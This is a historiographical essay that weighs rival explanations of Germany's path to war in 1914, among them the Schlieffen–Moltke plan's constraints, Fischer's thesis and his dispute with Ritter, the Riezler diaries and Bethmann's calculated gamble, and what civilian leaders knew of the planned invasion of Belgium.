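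The claim that civilians could not challenge the plan is harder to refute, because if it were true, the files would contain no challenge. Refuting it would take a case in which a minister objected and the General Staff gave way, or evidence that ministers kept silent because they liked what they heard. Snyder is inclined to think the civilians could have exercised control but chose not to, because a quick and decisive war appealed to them. This concedes a good deal to the other side, even though Snyder otherwise stresses the army's interests.

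### The missing alternative

The General Staff's decision in April 1913 to stop updating the Great Eastern Deployment is the main support for the second claim. The claim would fail if a usable eastern plan had survived, if the railway officers could have redirected the army in August 1914, or if civilians had been offered an eastern plan and turned it down.

A general staff can also deliberately leave a plan unwritten. Van Evera's example is Russia, whose government announced on 28 July that it would mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. Its generals then said they had no plan for this, and one told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that starting a partial mobilisation would make a general one impossible. Van Evera suspects the Russian staff had avoided preparing the smaller option for fear that civilians would use it, though he admits he has little direct evidence. He also thinks German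 and Russian generals exaggerated the difficulty of changing plans at the last minute.

Snyder has a similar suspicion about Berlin. After the Austrians complained that the Germans would give them little help against Russia, the General Staff tested a full attack in the east in a 1912 war game. The French overran Alsace-Lorraine before the Germans could win. According to Snyder, the organisers had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attackers and left unrealistically few German defenders, although games at the turn of the century had shown that a small force could hold the French. If he is right, the generals partly made the trap themselves, and a politician with independent military advice might have seen through it. This would support the organisational explanation but weaken Ritter's picture of the generals as honest technicians.

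### The cost of waiting

Soldiers and ministers all over Europe said in 1914 that waiting was too dangerous. Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Moltke warned Bethmann on 29 July that Germany's military situation was getting worse every day. Bethmann repeated the argument on 1 August, saying that if Germany fell behind, East and West Prussia and perhaps Posen and Silesia would be at the mercy of the Russians. Van Evera collects these statements to show that leaders believed moving first gave an advantage. He estimates that mobilising in secret actually gained two to four days at most, because the other side usually noticed within a day and responded a day or two later.

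Some evidence that the generals themselves thought they could wait counts against the claim. Falkenhayn remarked during the crisis that Germany could mobilise two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary and still finish first, though at other times he too wanted to strike early. Snyder doubts that any army believed two days would decide the war. The armies assembled well back from the frontier so that a surprise attack could not overwhelm them, and they did not all rush to mobilise when Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia. His objection holds for the main armies but not for Liège, where the attack depended on surprise. The German pressure for speed therefore came less from the race with Russia than the generals' warnings suggested, and more from the Liège operation, which they preferred not to mention.

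### The time left for diplomacy

The last claim also assumes that a few more days would have produced a settlement. British ministers acted as if they had those days. They did not know that German mobilisation meant war. Van Evera argues that they wasted effort on schemes for keeping the peace after the armies had mobilised, when they should have pressed Russia not to mobilise at all. The Germans had several chances to correct them and did not. Van Evera suspects, though he is guessing, that the soldiers' secrecy about Liège was part of the reason. Bethmann saw how little room the plan left him. If Russia mobilised, he said, "we could hardly sit and talk any longer", because Germany would have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning.

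Marc Trachtenberg, a historian and political scientist, doubts that the soldiers cut short a process that was heading for agreement. In the introduction to *New Light on 1914?*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), Robert Jervis explains that one of Trachtenberg's reasons is that the continental governments had given astonishingly little thought to the terms of a settlement. Trachtenberg also questions whether diplomacy and military preparation can be separated in a crisis, because the danger of war makes governments compromise. On this reasoning, a slower German plan might have given the diplomats more time but also put less pressure on them to compromise. It would be strong evidence against him if Vienna and St Petersburg were both close to accepting a serious draft settlement when Germany mobilised.

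Civilians had also used up much of the available time through steps that no railway timetable required. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to reply to its ultimatum, and Van Evera quotes a German diplomat who said that the declaration of war on 28 July was meant to forestall any mediation.

Holger Herwig, a historian of the German army, goes further in a chapter on the war plans reproduced in *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020). He writes that no government referred even in passing to an inexorable military timetable when it decided on war. In his account, civilian leaders weighed their chances and chose, and the deployment plans became important only afterward. That seems too strong, given what Bethmann said about having to strike immediately. Herwig's claim and Bethmann's remark can be reconciled if the timetable sped up the last days of the crisis but had little to do with the decision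 in early July to back Austria-Hungary and risk war with Russia.

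## The case that the civilian leaders chose war

Fritz Fischer, a historian at the University of Hamburg, made the opposite case, centred on the decision in early July to back Austria-Hungary. He argued that Germany's civilian leaders shared their generals' ambition to dominate Europe and encouraged an attack on Serbia knowing it could bring war with Russia and France. On this view, Bethmann accepted the Schlieffen–Moltke plan willingly because his government expected to win with it, and the Russian mobilisation allowed Germany to start the war while appearing to defend itself.

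Fischer made this case in two books. *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961, roughly "reaching for world power") dealt mainly with German aims during the war, and in it he gave Germany only "a considerable part" of the responsibility for starting the war. By *Krieg der Illusionen* (1969, translated as *War of Illusions*), which covers 1911 to 1914, he considered German responsibility primary and claimed that the emperor and his advisers had settled on war in December 1912 and used the murder at Sarajevo to begin it. His assistant Imanuel Geiss published two volumes of documents on the July Crisis in 1963 and declared in 1972 that nobody could still deny Germany's predominant part. John Röhl, later the biographer of Wilhelm II, supplied the most disputed document about the 1912 meeting.

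Fischer also offered a domestic motive. He thought the ruling classes hoped that a successful war would ease social tensions and protect their position against the Social Democrats, the largest party in the Reichstag. Few historians still accept this. Bethmann predicted in June 1914 that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones. The French historian Raymond Poidevin, who worked extensively in the German archives, found no document in which business leaders called for war. Dale Copeland, a political scientist who broadly sides with Fischer, concedes in the 2017 forum by Jervis and colleagues that the domestic part of the thesis may be dead, but maintains that the other part, the wish to fight before Russia grew too strong, is "alive and well".

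### The September Programme

Fischer's first book caused a sensation because of a memorandum he had found in the files of the Reich Chancellery. Bethmann had sent it to Clemens von Delbrück, his deputy in Berlin, on 9 September 1914 as provisional guidance for a peace settlement. He described the general aim as security for Germany in west and east "for all imaginable time". Under its terms, France would lose the iron ore of Briey and pay an indemnity so large that it could not rearm for fifteen to twenty years. Belgium would cede Liège and become a vassal state, and Luxembourg would join the German Reich. A customs union under German leadership would run from France to Poland. Russia would have to withdraw as far as possible from the German frontier and give up its rule over non-Russian peoples.

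The memorandum undermined the view that Bethmann was a moderate chancellor whom the soldiers had dragged into war. His secretary, Kurt Riezler, had drafted it, and its terms went well beyond defending the frontiers of 1914. Fischer saw it as part of a continuous policy. He argued that the July Crisis makes sense only as a stage between the "world policy" Germany had pursued since the 1890s and the aims it adopted during the war.

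The memorandum's date is a problem for this argument. In early September the German army seemed close to defeating France, although it began its retreat from the Marne on the day Bethmann sent the memorandum. Governments that expect to win usually ask for more than they went to war for, and Bethmann, who had to answer to the emperor, the army and the Reichstag, had reasons to show some ambition. Marc Trachtenberg compares Fischer's method to explaining a man's death by his smoking and drinking when he died in a plane crash. He finds no direct evidence that Germany's leaders were reaching for world power in July. Stephen Schuker, who defends Fischer in the same forum, replies that Germany pursued aggressive aims throughout the war and that the Nazis later revived somewhat similar ones, which calls for an explanation. It does, but the explanation need not be that Bethmann held those aims in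 July, and the memorandum shows only what he was prepared to do with a victory.

### The quarrel with Ritter

Gerhard Ritter reviewed Fischer's first book in 1962 in the *Historische Zeitschrift*, the leading German historical journal, under the title "A New War-Guilt Thesis?" German readers recognized the allusion to Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles, which had made Germany accept responsibility for the losses caused by a war that its aggression had imposed on the Allies. The German Foreign Office had created a division to fight the charge, published forty volumes of heavily edited documents, and paid scholars who rejected it.

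Ritter accused Fischer of selecting his quotations and reading every doubtful point against his own country. He denied that Berlin had a plan to dominate Europe. Germany had faced heavily armed enemies since 1905, he wrote, and could not abandon its only reliable ally. He told readers not to take seriously the emperor's warlike marginal notes on dispatches, and he dismissed the war aims of 1914–18 as patriots' pipe dreams. He considered Moltke's fears understandable, a more lenient view of Moltke than in his own work on the Schlieffen Plan. He held that Bethmann had tried to keep the war local until the military timetable overtook him.

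The dispute mattered outside the universities because almost all West Germans accepted that the Nazis had caused the Second World War. If Germany had also caused the first, they could no longer easily treat Hitler as an aberration in an otherwise respectable national history. Many professors had also had careers under the Nazis that they preferred not to discuss. Theodor Schieder, who edited the journal in which Ritter's review appeared, had helped to shape Nazi policy in eastern Europe, according to Schuker. He telephoned the Foreign Office to warn of a "national catastrophe". Fischer himself had joined the Nazi party in 1938, but he rejected its ideas after two years as a prisoner of war and long contact with British and American academics.

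In 1964 the West German embassy in Washington proposed to sponsor an American lecture tour by Fischer. Ritter telephoned the foreign minister and called Fischer's claims worse than the war-guilt clause. The government withdrew the money, and twelve American historians found another sponsor. That September, on the twenty-fifth anniversary of Hitler's attack on Poland, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard repeated that no power bore sole guilt for 1914. Schuker takes much of this story from Hartmut Pogge von Strandmann, who had helped Fischer with his research, so it may make Fischer's opponents look worse than they were.

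The two sides met in Berlin in October 1964 at the congress of German historians. Fritz Stern of Columbia University asked whether one could describe modern German history as a series of industrial accidents without wondering whether something was wrong with the firm. Schuker thinks Stern won the debate. Ritter asked what this American from nowhere could tell them about German history, though Stern was born in Breslau and fled with his family in 1938. Within a few years Stern himself wrote that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had consciously risked a world war, but that no evidence showed he had done so to win German hegemony.

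### The meeting of 8 December 1912

Fischer's second book dated the decision for war a year and a half earlier. In the autumn of 1912 Serbia, victorious in a war against the Ottoman Empire, demanded a corridor to the Adriatic, which Austria-Hungary refused to accept. Bethmann told the Reichstag on 2 December that Germany would stand by its ally. The next day Lord Haldane warned the German ambassador in London that Britain could not allow France to be crushed. When Wilhelm heard this, he summoned his senior generals and admirals to the palace in Berlin.

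Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, head of the emperor's naval cabinet, described the discussion in a diary entry translated as *The "War Council" (December 1912)*. Moltke wanted war, "the sooner the better". Tirpitz, the navy secretary, said the navy would prefer to delay it by a year and a half. Moltke objected that the navy would not be ready even then and that the army's position would worsen, because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. Müller wrote that the meeting had achieved almost nothing. In the German text, *Der „Kriegsrat“ (Dezember 1912)*, he also complained that Moltke did not draw the logical conclusion, which was to send Russia or France an ultimatum and so start the war with right on Germany's side.

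In *Beginning the Great War*, a 2014 debate between Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, Röhl says that the editor of Müller's printed diary deliberately falsified the entry containing this complaint, so that Müller seemed merely to dismiss the meeting. Röhl found the original and gave Fischer his article on it before publication in 1969. The full text makes Müller look much more warlike, but he was complaining because the meeting had ended without a decision to fight.

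Bethmann was not at the meeting and learned days later that Wilhelm and Moltke favoured an early war. Thomas Otte, a historian of diplomacy, reports that he dismissed it as the Kaiser "playing war again". Mombauer notes that a declaration of war needed the chancellor's countersignature, so the officers could not have decided on one without him. Fischer recognised this difficulty but argued that Bethmann quickly adopted an "energetic pro-war policy" and urged the emperor to prepare the nation psychologically. He cited a memorandum that Bethmann wrote on 14 December. Trachtenberg checked it and found that Bethmann had called the new army and navy proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first sight, demanded that neither service commit itself with the emperor behind his back, and forbidden any press agitation for them.

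Schuker concedes that Fischer should have written only that Bethmann had accustomed himself to the prospect of war, but calls the difference a matter of parsing words. That is too generous, because many European ministers had accustomed themselves to the prospect, and the thesis holds only if Bethmann worked towards war.

Otte adds that Germany did not prepare systematically for war after the meeting or coordinate a plan with Austria-Hungary, even in July 1914. Röhl answers that the meeting led to the army law of 1913 and to a decision to wait until the widened Kiel Canal could take the largest battleships, the first of which passed through on 25 July 1914. The larger army did make the summer of 1914 a better time to fight. However, states also enlarge armies and canals because they fear war, and one ship's passage is weak evidence that Germany was following a timetable. In 1988 Fischer denied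 ever claiming that the "war council" had planned the war, although he plainly had.

Röhl has since proposed instead that Germany had decided in November 1912 to fight if an Austrian war with Serbia brought in Russia, and that the December meeting was a panicky retreat from this decision after the British warning. In his account the civilians took the lead. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, Jagow's predecessor at the Foreign Office, promised Vienna support on 19 November. On 28 November Bethmann told the heads of the south German governments that Germany would have to stand beside Austria-Hungary if it fought for its position as a great power, whatever the cause. He added that he wished to avoid war for as long as honour allowed.

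This is better evidence for civilian responsibility than anything in Müller's diary, though Röhl also says that Moltke virtually dictated the chancellor's words. Röhl takes that as proof of coordination, but Ritter could have taken it as proof of military influence. The outcome is easier to interpret, because Germany withdrew its promise, Austria-Hungary did not attack, and Moltke's plan did not prevent the leaders from backing down. They did so, however, before any Russian general mobilisation had put them under time pressure.

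### Preventive war and the promise to Austria-Hungary

Moltke kept looking for civilian support. On 12 May 1914 he met Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, at Karlsbad. According to a passage that Röhl quotes in the debate by Levy and colleagues, the two men agreed that conditions were still favourable but that the statesmen could not yet be "won over for any energetic measures". About a week later Moltke told Jagow that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years they would be so strong that he would not know how to deal with them. The magazine Mental Floss quotes his conclusion that "there was no alternative to waging a preventive war". Jagow, who recorded the conversation, said he had refused. Seven weeks before the crisis, the two chiefs of staff did not believe that the civilians shared their wish for war, and Jagow's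 answer suggests they were right.

After the murder at Sarajevo, Wilhelm received the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, Count Szögyény, on 5 July. Before lunch he warned of "a serious European complication", and after it he promised loyal support and advised Vienna to act quickly. Bethmann confirmed the promise the next day. Jagow was on his honeymoon and Moltke, the author of Germany's war plan, was at a spa in Karlsbad, so both were absent when Germany made its most important commitment of the crisis. Wilhelm consulted other officers on 5 July, but mobilisation had not begun and the decision was not constrained by railway timetables.

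Historians disagree about what the emperor and chancellor thought they were promising. A diary from that day records a shared view that Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved fast. Arthur Zimmermann, standing in for Jagow, apparently put the chance of a general war at 90 per cent. Fischer inferred that the government had decided on a continental war, but Trachtenberg finds no proof of this in Fischer's chapter on the first week of July. Geiss wrote in 1965 that at that stage most German leaders did not expect Russia to intervene. Otte thinks the offer was casual, with little planning behind it, and calls the Germans "criminally stupid" rather than criminal in intent.

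Jack Levy, a political scientist, thinks Berlin saw a local war as desirable, a continental war as tolerable, and a world war involving Britain as the worst outcome. Copeland claims instead that the Germans preferred a continental war to a local one. Levy's ranking fits the evidence of early July better. It also explains why Bethmann could refuse to seek a war with Russia in the spring and then accept the risk of one in the summer.

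The army was less ambivalent. Lambi, a historian of the German navy, finds that the army saw the crisis as the chance for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912, and that the General Staff and the War Ministry seemed to agree on the timing. Their reasons included German superiority in howitzers and the disruption in France caused by lengthening military service from two years to three. Bethmann later accepted part of this argument. "In a certain sense it was a preventive war", he told a politician in February 1918, explaining that the soldiers had said Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. After more than three years of war, he had reason to share the blame with the generals, but he did not claim that they had overruled him.

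### Fischer's use of documents

Trachtenberg also objected to Fischer's use of a quotation from Bethmann. Fischer argued that the Russian general mobilisation of 30 July did not force Germany to fight, and quoted Bethmann telling the Prussian ministers that day that Russia did not want war and that Austria had driven it to mobilise. Other historians repeated the quotation as an admission by the chancellor. In the full passage, Bethmann was summarising the Russian foreign minister's excuses, which the German ambassador had reported from St Petersburg, and he went on to dispute them. He was also talking about the partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. Berlin did not learn of the general mobilisation until the following morning.

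The other disputed text is Jagow's letter of 18 July to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London. Fischer wrote that Jagow considered a struggle between Teuton and Slav inevitable and the present the best moment for it. In fact, Jagow wrote that Russian feeling was growing more hostile and that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years, and concluded that it would probably avoid war now, so the conflict could stay local. Schuker points out that Fischer left out nothing that would change the general sense, since Jagow also wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from a fight if the opportunity arose. Schuker's reading of Jagow's attitude is more convincing, though Fischer should not have attributed to Jagow a claim he did not make. Jagow hoped for a local war and was willing to accept a larger one. Lichnowsky understood him that way and answered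 that the General Staff had talked of such wars since Bismarck's time without Russia ever attacking.

Trachtenberg and Schuker also disagree about which witnesses to believe. Fischer quoted Müller, who wrote as war broke out that the mood was brilliant and that the government had managed to make Germany appear the attacked party. Röhl quoted a Bavarian general who saw "beaming faces everywhere" in the War Ministry. Against this evidence, Trachtenberg cites Bethmann's remark on 30 July that "control had been lost". Schuker trusts the private diaries more, because Bethmann was speaking semi-publicly and wanted the Social Democrats to hear that the government had worked for peace. This is a good reason to distrust Bethmann's remark, but the diaries mostly describe how officers felt. Müller's praise shows that the civilians had presented the war skilfully, but it doesn't show that they had wanted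 it.

Schuker's general defence of Fischer is that he worked under hard conditions. Fischer began in 1955–56, soon after the Allies returned the captured files, and travelled between archives with a secretary and Geiss when copying facilities were rudimentary. He and his team cut the English editions by a third, which may explain some distortions. The cuts cannot explain the claim about the December 1912 memorandum, because Trachtenberg also gives its page in the German edition.

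The misreading of the 30 July speech weakens Fischer's argument most, because he used the speech to argue that Bethmann knew Germany could safely wait after a Russian mobilisation. Fischer also quoted Bethmann's remark, made about a week earlier, that a Russian mobilisation would leave no time to talk. Correcting the misreading removes a proof that the Russian mobilisation was only a pretext, but the earlier remark still shows that Bethmann knew the danger before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

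## The case for a calculated risk that failed

A third interpretation of July 1914 is that Bethmann knowingly took a risk that failed, and was neither the helpless chancellor Ritter described nor the willing one Fischer did. On this view, he hoped for a short war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, was prepared to fight Russia and France if that went wrong, and dreaded a war that also brought in Britain. The historian Konrad Jarausch made this case in his article *The Illusion of Limited War* (2012, first published in 1969), using the diary of Bethmann's assistant Kurt Riezler, which few people had seen in 1969.

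Riezler joined the foreign service in 1909 and worked for the chancellor from 1912, drafting directives and discussing politics with him. He also wrote two books on world politics. In 1966 the historian Andreas Hillgruber connected Bethmann's conduct in the crisis with Riezler's theory of calculated risk. Jarausch is more careful about this link. He thinks Bethmann was more cautious than his assistant, and relies on what Riezler heard Bethmann say.

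### How Bethmann hoped to win

After promising German support to Vienna on 6 July, Bethmann explained his reasoning to Riezler at Hohenfinow, his estate near Berlin. He said that Austria-Hungary was getting weaker and Russia stronger. Once the Russians had finished their strategic railways in Poland, he believed, Germany's position would be untenable. If Germany encouraged the Austrians to act, they would say it had pushed them into it, but if it discouraged them, they would say it had deserted them and might turn to the western powers. He had restrained them during the Balkan wars of 1912–13, but he thought this would be harder after the murder of the heir to their throne.

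The attack on Serbia had to come quickly, while the murder still shocked Europe. Riezler's note of 11 July describes the aim as "a rapid fait accompli and afterwards friendship towards the Entente". France would be frightened and advise Russia not to act. Russia would then conclude that its allies were of little use and come to terms with Germany. Bulgaria and Turkey would join the Triple Alliance, leaving Serbia isolated. Bethmann therefore hoped to break up the Entente through a war in which Germany would not have to fight.

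The Austrians were slow. Their foreign minister, Count Berchtold, first had to win over the Hungarian premier, István Tisza, and officials took weeks to assemble the evidence against Serbia. The ultimatum reached Belgrade 25 days after the murder. Bethmann had also assumed that Britain would help to contain a Balkan war, as it had in 1913. But on 27 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, made it known that he could stand aside only while the quarrel remained between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

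Jarausch blames Austrian delay for much of what followed, including Grey's intervention and the Russian mobilisation. Riezler thought the same in mid-August. But even a quick defeat of Serbia would have required Russia to stand by, and Bethmann had told Berchtold in February 1913 that Russia could hardly do so without an immense loss of prestige. When Bethmann's deputy, Delbrück, heard of the planned ultimatum on 9 July, he said, "That means war." Bethmann replied that he expected to keep any war local.

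### Can the diary be trusted?

Bethmann's own papers burned or disappeared at Hohenfinow in 1945. Riezler's notes are the closest source to the chancellor's thinking in July 1914. The Bayerische Akademie der Wissenschaften, whose historical commission sponsored the printed diary, has called them the only access to his thinking. That is slightly too strong, since some of Bethmann's letters to friends survive.

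Riezler died in 1955. His brother Walter then destroyed the pre-war volumes of Riezler's diary, according to the Leo Baeck Institute's *Meine liebe Käthe*, an account of Riezler's letters. Jarausch (1988), in *Revising German History*, recalls that Hans Rothfels and other West German historians had advised Walter against publishing the rest. Riezler's daughter let Jarausch and Fritz Stern read a typescript. *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie* (1972) reports that the historian Karl Dietrich Erdmann eventually persuaded her to release the manuscripts, against the original terms of her father's will. Erdmann published them that year.

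Reviewers criticised Erdmann's edition of the diaries almost at once, and the dispute became public in 1983. Fischer published a polemic about the "state secret" surrounding the diaries and accused Erdmann of editing them selectively to show Germany in a good light. Bernd Sösemann, who had criticised the edition since 1974, published an article in the *Historische Zeitschrift* examining the text's authenticity. Erdmann replied in the same volume and insisted in the weekly *Die Zeit* that the diaries were genuine.

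The main suspicion is that Riezler himself rewrote the July entries after the event. The Leo Baeck Institute considers this likely, and Sösemann (2016) states in *Riezler, Kurt* that someone later rewrote some of the entries for July and August 1914. Sösemann still thinks they are important evidence of Bethmann's intentions and of his attempts to justify himself. In 2014 he published a critical edition of the entries from 7 July to 15 August. Riezler took no notes at the climax of the crisis and summarised those days on 15 August, when he already knew the outcome.

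If Riezler revised his diary after the war had begun, he could easily have given Bethmann more foresight than he had shown. It is therefore risky to rely on remarks such as "An attack on Serbia can lead to world war", or on the entry of 14 July in which Bethmann calls his policy a leap in the dark. But other documents support the outline of the gamble. On 15 July Bethmann wrote to the governor of Alsace-Lorraine that if France could be brought to plead for peace in St Petersburg, the Franco-Russian alliance would suffer. In June 1915 he told Bülow, his predecessor, that Germany's situation had forced it into "a policy of utmost risk". The diary is much harder to replace as evidence of how Bethmann ranked a larger war against peace.

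### The outcomes and the western plan

Jarausch ranks the three possible wars for Bethmann in the same order as Jack Levy ranks them for Berlin. The table also includes success without fighting.

| Outcome | What Bethmann saw in it | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic success | Prestige for Austria-Hungary and a divided Entente | Serbia or its protectors giving way |
| Local war | The same gains, with Serbia beaten and new allies in the Balkans | Russia staying out |
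| Continental war | A good chance of victory, according to the General Staff, and relief from Russian pressure | Britain staying out |
| World war | An unacceptable danger | Britain or another great power joining Germany's enemies |

It is uncertain whether Berlin preferred a local war to a diplomatic victory. In Jarausch's view, Wilhelm abandoned the original strategy on 28 July when he decided that Vienna should be content with a diplomatic triumph, which Berlin had thought too little to revive Austria-Hungary. Yet Riezler wrote in August that Austria would have won a diplomatic victory if it had acted faster, and he apparently did not regard this as second best.

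Bethmann was betting that Russia would stay out of a war over Serbia and that, if Russia came in, Britain would not. The Schlieffen–Moltke plan had little effect on the first bet but made the second a very poor one, because a war with Russia would begin with the invasion of Belgium and France. Marc Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, thinks that Britain would probably have remained neutral if the Germans had left both countries alone. According to him, the British prime minister assured the Germans of this at the last minute. Germany's strategy instead almost guaranteed a war with all three Entente powers, and he remarks that a child could have seen the problem.

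Bethmann received bad advice about Britain. Wilhelm von Stumm, who handled British affairs at the Foreign Office, played down the danger of British intervention before the decision of 5 July and admitted after the war that he had advised the chancellor wrongly. On 23 July Bethmann told the Kaiser only that Britain was unlikely to enter the fighting "immediately", not that it would stay neutral.

On the night of 29 July, Bethmann tried to keep a continental war from becoming a world war by making an offer to the British ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen. If Britain remained neutral, Germany would take no European territory from France and would respect the Netherlands. It would also guarantee Belgium's borders if Belgium did not side against Germany, but Bethmann could not say what French actions might force the German army to do during the war. Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign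 Office, commented that the proposals brought discredit on the statesman who made them. Bethmann was asking the British to accept in advance an invasion of Belgium, the act most likely to bring Britain into the war. In a note that November about his last meeting with Goschen, he still distinguished the two wars. He recalled saying that war with France and Russia was disaster enough, and that only Britain had made it a world catastrophe.

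### Risk as a means of bargaining

Trachtenberg doubts that diplomacy and military preparation can be separated. He draws on Thomas Schelling, an American economist who described crises between nuclear powers as competitions in risk-taking. In such a contest, each side does something dangerous to show that it cares more about the outcome, and the shared fear of disaster pushes one or both towards a compromise. Trachtenberg writes that credibility and risk are "two sides to a coin", since a threat that carries no danger convinces nobody.

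He applies this to the last week of July. The Germans insisted on a local war as long as they thought Russia was bluffing. On 29 July Bethmann learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning he told Vienna to accept a negotiated solution, saying that Germany would not let its ally drag it "wantonly and without regard to our advice" into a world war. Grey also became more active on the 29th and told the Germans that mediation could secure full satisfaction for Austria-Hungary. The Russian measures had therefore helped start the negotiations that general mobilisation later cut short.

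Danger can also push leaders toward war. A German leader might reason that if Russia was already so hostile while Germany could still hold its own, it would be impossible to live with later, so Germany had better fight now. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann felt both pressures that night and that the crisis could easily have ended differently.

The argument is a poor defence of how Bethmann bargained, because he accepted the danger of brinkmanship but left himself few ways to gain from it. A threat can influence only people who understand it, and according to Riezler, Bethmann feared on 27 July that the British and French did not believe that German mobilisation meant war. Trachtenberg also asks why Germany did not agree to talks and then make demands that Russia would refuse but Britain would find reasonable. This might have kept Britain out of a war, or split the Entente without one.

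Jarausch and Trachtenberg explain the telegram of 30 July differently, and the difference affects the ranking of Bethmann's preferences. Jarausch thinks Bethmann put serious pressure on Vienna because British intervention was becoming likely, which suggests that he would have accepted a war with Russia and France alone. Trachtenberg believes the Russian mobilisation was enough to change his mind, which would mean he preferred a settlement even to that war. The news of both developments arrived within hours, so the telegram alone cannot show which explanation is right.

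### Copeland's objection

Dale Copeland agrees with Trachtenberg that mobilisation schedules did not force the politicians into war, but says that Trachtenberg misunderstood what the politicians wanted. As Copeland reads him, Trachtenberg describes a game of "chicken", in which both players want the other to give way, but each would rather give way than crash. In this version, Germany ranked a local war first, then a negotiated peace, the status quo and a continental war. Copeland instead describes "deadlock", in which at least one player prefers the fight to any agreement on offer. He ranks a continental war with Austria-Hungary's support as Germany's first choice, followed by a local war, a negotiated peace and the status quo. Both rankings put a continental war without Austria-Hungary last.

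Copeland's first argument is that Berlin restrained Vienna in 1912–13 but urged it on in 1914. He attributes the change to the state of German armaments and reads Bethmann's letter of February 1913 as advice to wait for a better moment. Bethmann does write there of settling the conflict later "in conditions essentially more favorable to us", but he does not say that he means a continental war. In a letter from later that year, which Copeland also quotes, Bethmann warned Berchtold that using force would mean a European war and would seriously affect Germany's vital interests. In March 1912 he had written to the emperor that it would be a sin to conjure up a war when neither honour nor vital interests were in danger, even with total victory in sight. In July 1914 he thought that a vital interest was at stake, which explains his change of policy even if he had not wanted a war with Russia and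 France all along.

Copeland's second argument depends on the wording of Riezler's entry for 8 July. Bethmann said that Germany could win if war came from the east, and then considered what would happen if it did not. In Copeland's translation, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting the Entente, so he infers that Bethmann saw peace as second best. Jarausch quotes the same sentence without "still" and introduces it with his own words, "And better yet". The German phrase, *doch noch*, favours Copeland's translation, but it can mean merely that something could be gained even then. Riezler may also have rewritten the entry, which makes it a poor basis for so fine a distinction. Copeland also dates some remarks to 6 July that Jarausch cites under 7 and 8 July.

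Finally, Copeland asks why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it intended to fight there. He believes Bethmann wanted to prevent a last-minute settlement. As evidence he cites an official in Berlin who reportedly said on 31 July that the government's only fear was that Russia would back down. The story passed through a neutral diplomat to the British ambassador in St Petersburg, who published it in his memoirs in 1923. Copeland also cites Moltke. When Wilhelm briefly thought on 1 August that France would stay neutral, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back out as well. This complaint is good evidence that Moltke wanted war, which few historians doubt, but it is of little use in judging Bethmann's motives.

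The telegram of 30 July is also hard to reconcile with Copeland's ranking. Supporters of his view can reply that Bethmann was preparing to blame Russia, and that he had told his ambassador in Vienna two days earlier that Germany must do so. But Copeland himself writes that Berlin constantly worried that Austria-Hungary would lose its nerve. If Bethmann wanted a continental war and needed Austrian help to fight it, telling Vienna that Germany might not follow would have been a strange risk. For simplicity, Copeland also leaves Britain out of his rankings in the forum and deals with it in a book published in 2000. The omission is serious because, under its war plan, Germany could not start the continental war he describes without making British entry likely.

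### Did the plan constrain a man who knew it?

By 31 July, Bethmann did not have the option of a smaller war and had no authority over the army's orders. Jarausch writes that the emperor's power of command had reduced Bethmann to one adviser among several, and that the decision to invade Belgium was made over his strongest protests. Jarausch also thinks that Bethmann failed to consider in early July that the generals might force him to act.

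In early July, however, the plan did not oblige him to support an attack on Serbia, though it determined how much he stood to lose if Russia intervened. His fear of how powerful Russia would become in a few years pushed him towards the gamble, and the General Staff's forecasts contributed to that fear. Two General Staff studies, on the Russian railways and on Russia's growing power, reached Zimmermann at the Foreign Office the day before his first meeting with Hoyos.

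Ignorance of the war plan would be a better excuse for Bethmann. Jarausch cites research showing that he knew the plan in general but had not grasped all its diplomatic consequences. This is plausible for the details but much less so for Britain's response. Berlin had known of Haldane's warning since December 1912, and on 4 June 1914 Bethmann told the Bavarian envoy that, even if Britain avoided provocation, it would join Germany's enemies in a war. He could see that an attack on France would probably bring Britain in without knowing which day the troops would cross the frontier.

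He later defended the invasion in an unpublished reply to Tirpitz, arguing that the highest military authority had judged Germany lost without the initiative. German diplomats had tried and failed to have the plan revised in 1913, so he had some reason to regard it as fixed. But that was a reason to be more cautious when the Austrians asked for support, because he could still refuse to risk a war whose conduct he would not control.

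## What the chancellors and foreign ministers knew about Belgium

Bethmann expected well before the crisis that Britain would join a war against Germany. The most likely cause was the march through Belgium, and he could have done something about it only if he knew of the plan in time. Prussia was one of the powers that had guaranteed Belgian neutrality, so the General Staff was planning to break a promise, and the civilian government would have to answer for it. The military first raised the subject with the government fourteen years before the war.

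### Schlieffen's question and Holstein's answer

Schlieffen had been considering a march into Belgium since 1897, but he seems to have said nothing to the government until May 1900. He then sent Count Bogdan von Hutten-Czapski, an officer with good connections at court, to sound out Friedrich von Holstein rather than going to the chancellor, Prince Hohenlohe. Holstein was a senior official who steered much of German foreign policy from behind the scenes. Hutten-Czapski was to tell him that the General Staff might not let international agreements restrict it in a war on two fronts. Holstein answered that if the chief of the General Staff, "and particularly a strategic authority such as Schlieffen", thought the step necessary, diplomats had a duty to adjust to it and prepare for it in every possible way.

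Historians read Holstein's answer differently. In passages from separate histories collected in *Schlieffen Plan*, Geoffrey Wawro treats Holstein as the spokesman of his colleagues and remarks on how easily Schlieffen persuaded them, while Walter Görlitz writes that Holstein preferred to leave the matter alone and probably hoped that the occasion would never arise. The two readings are compatible, but later events fit Görlitz's better. Holstein had promised that diplomacy would prepare the way, yet over the next fourteen years the Foreign Office did very little to prepare either Belgium or Britain. The wording of his answer rests on Hutten-Czapski's memoirs, published in the 1930s.

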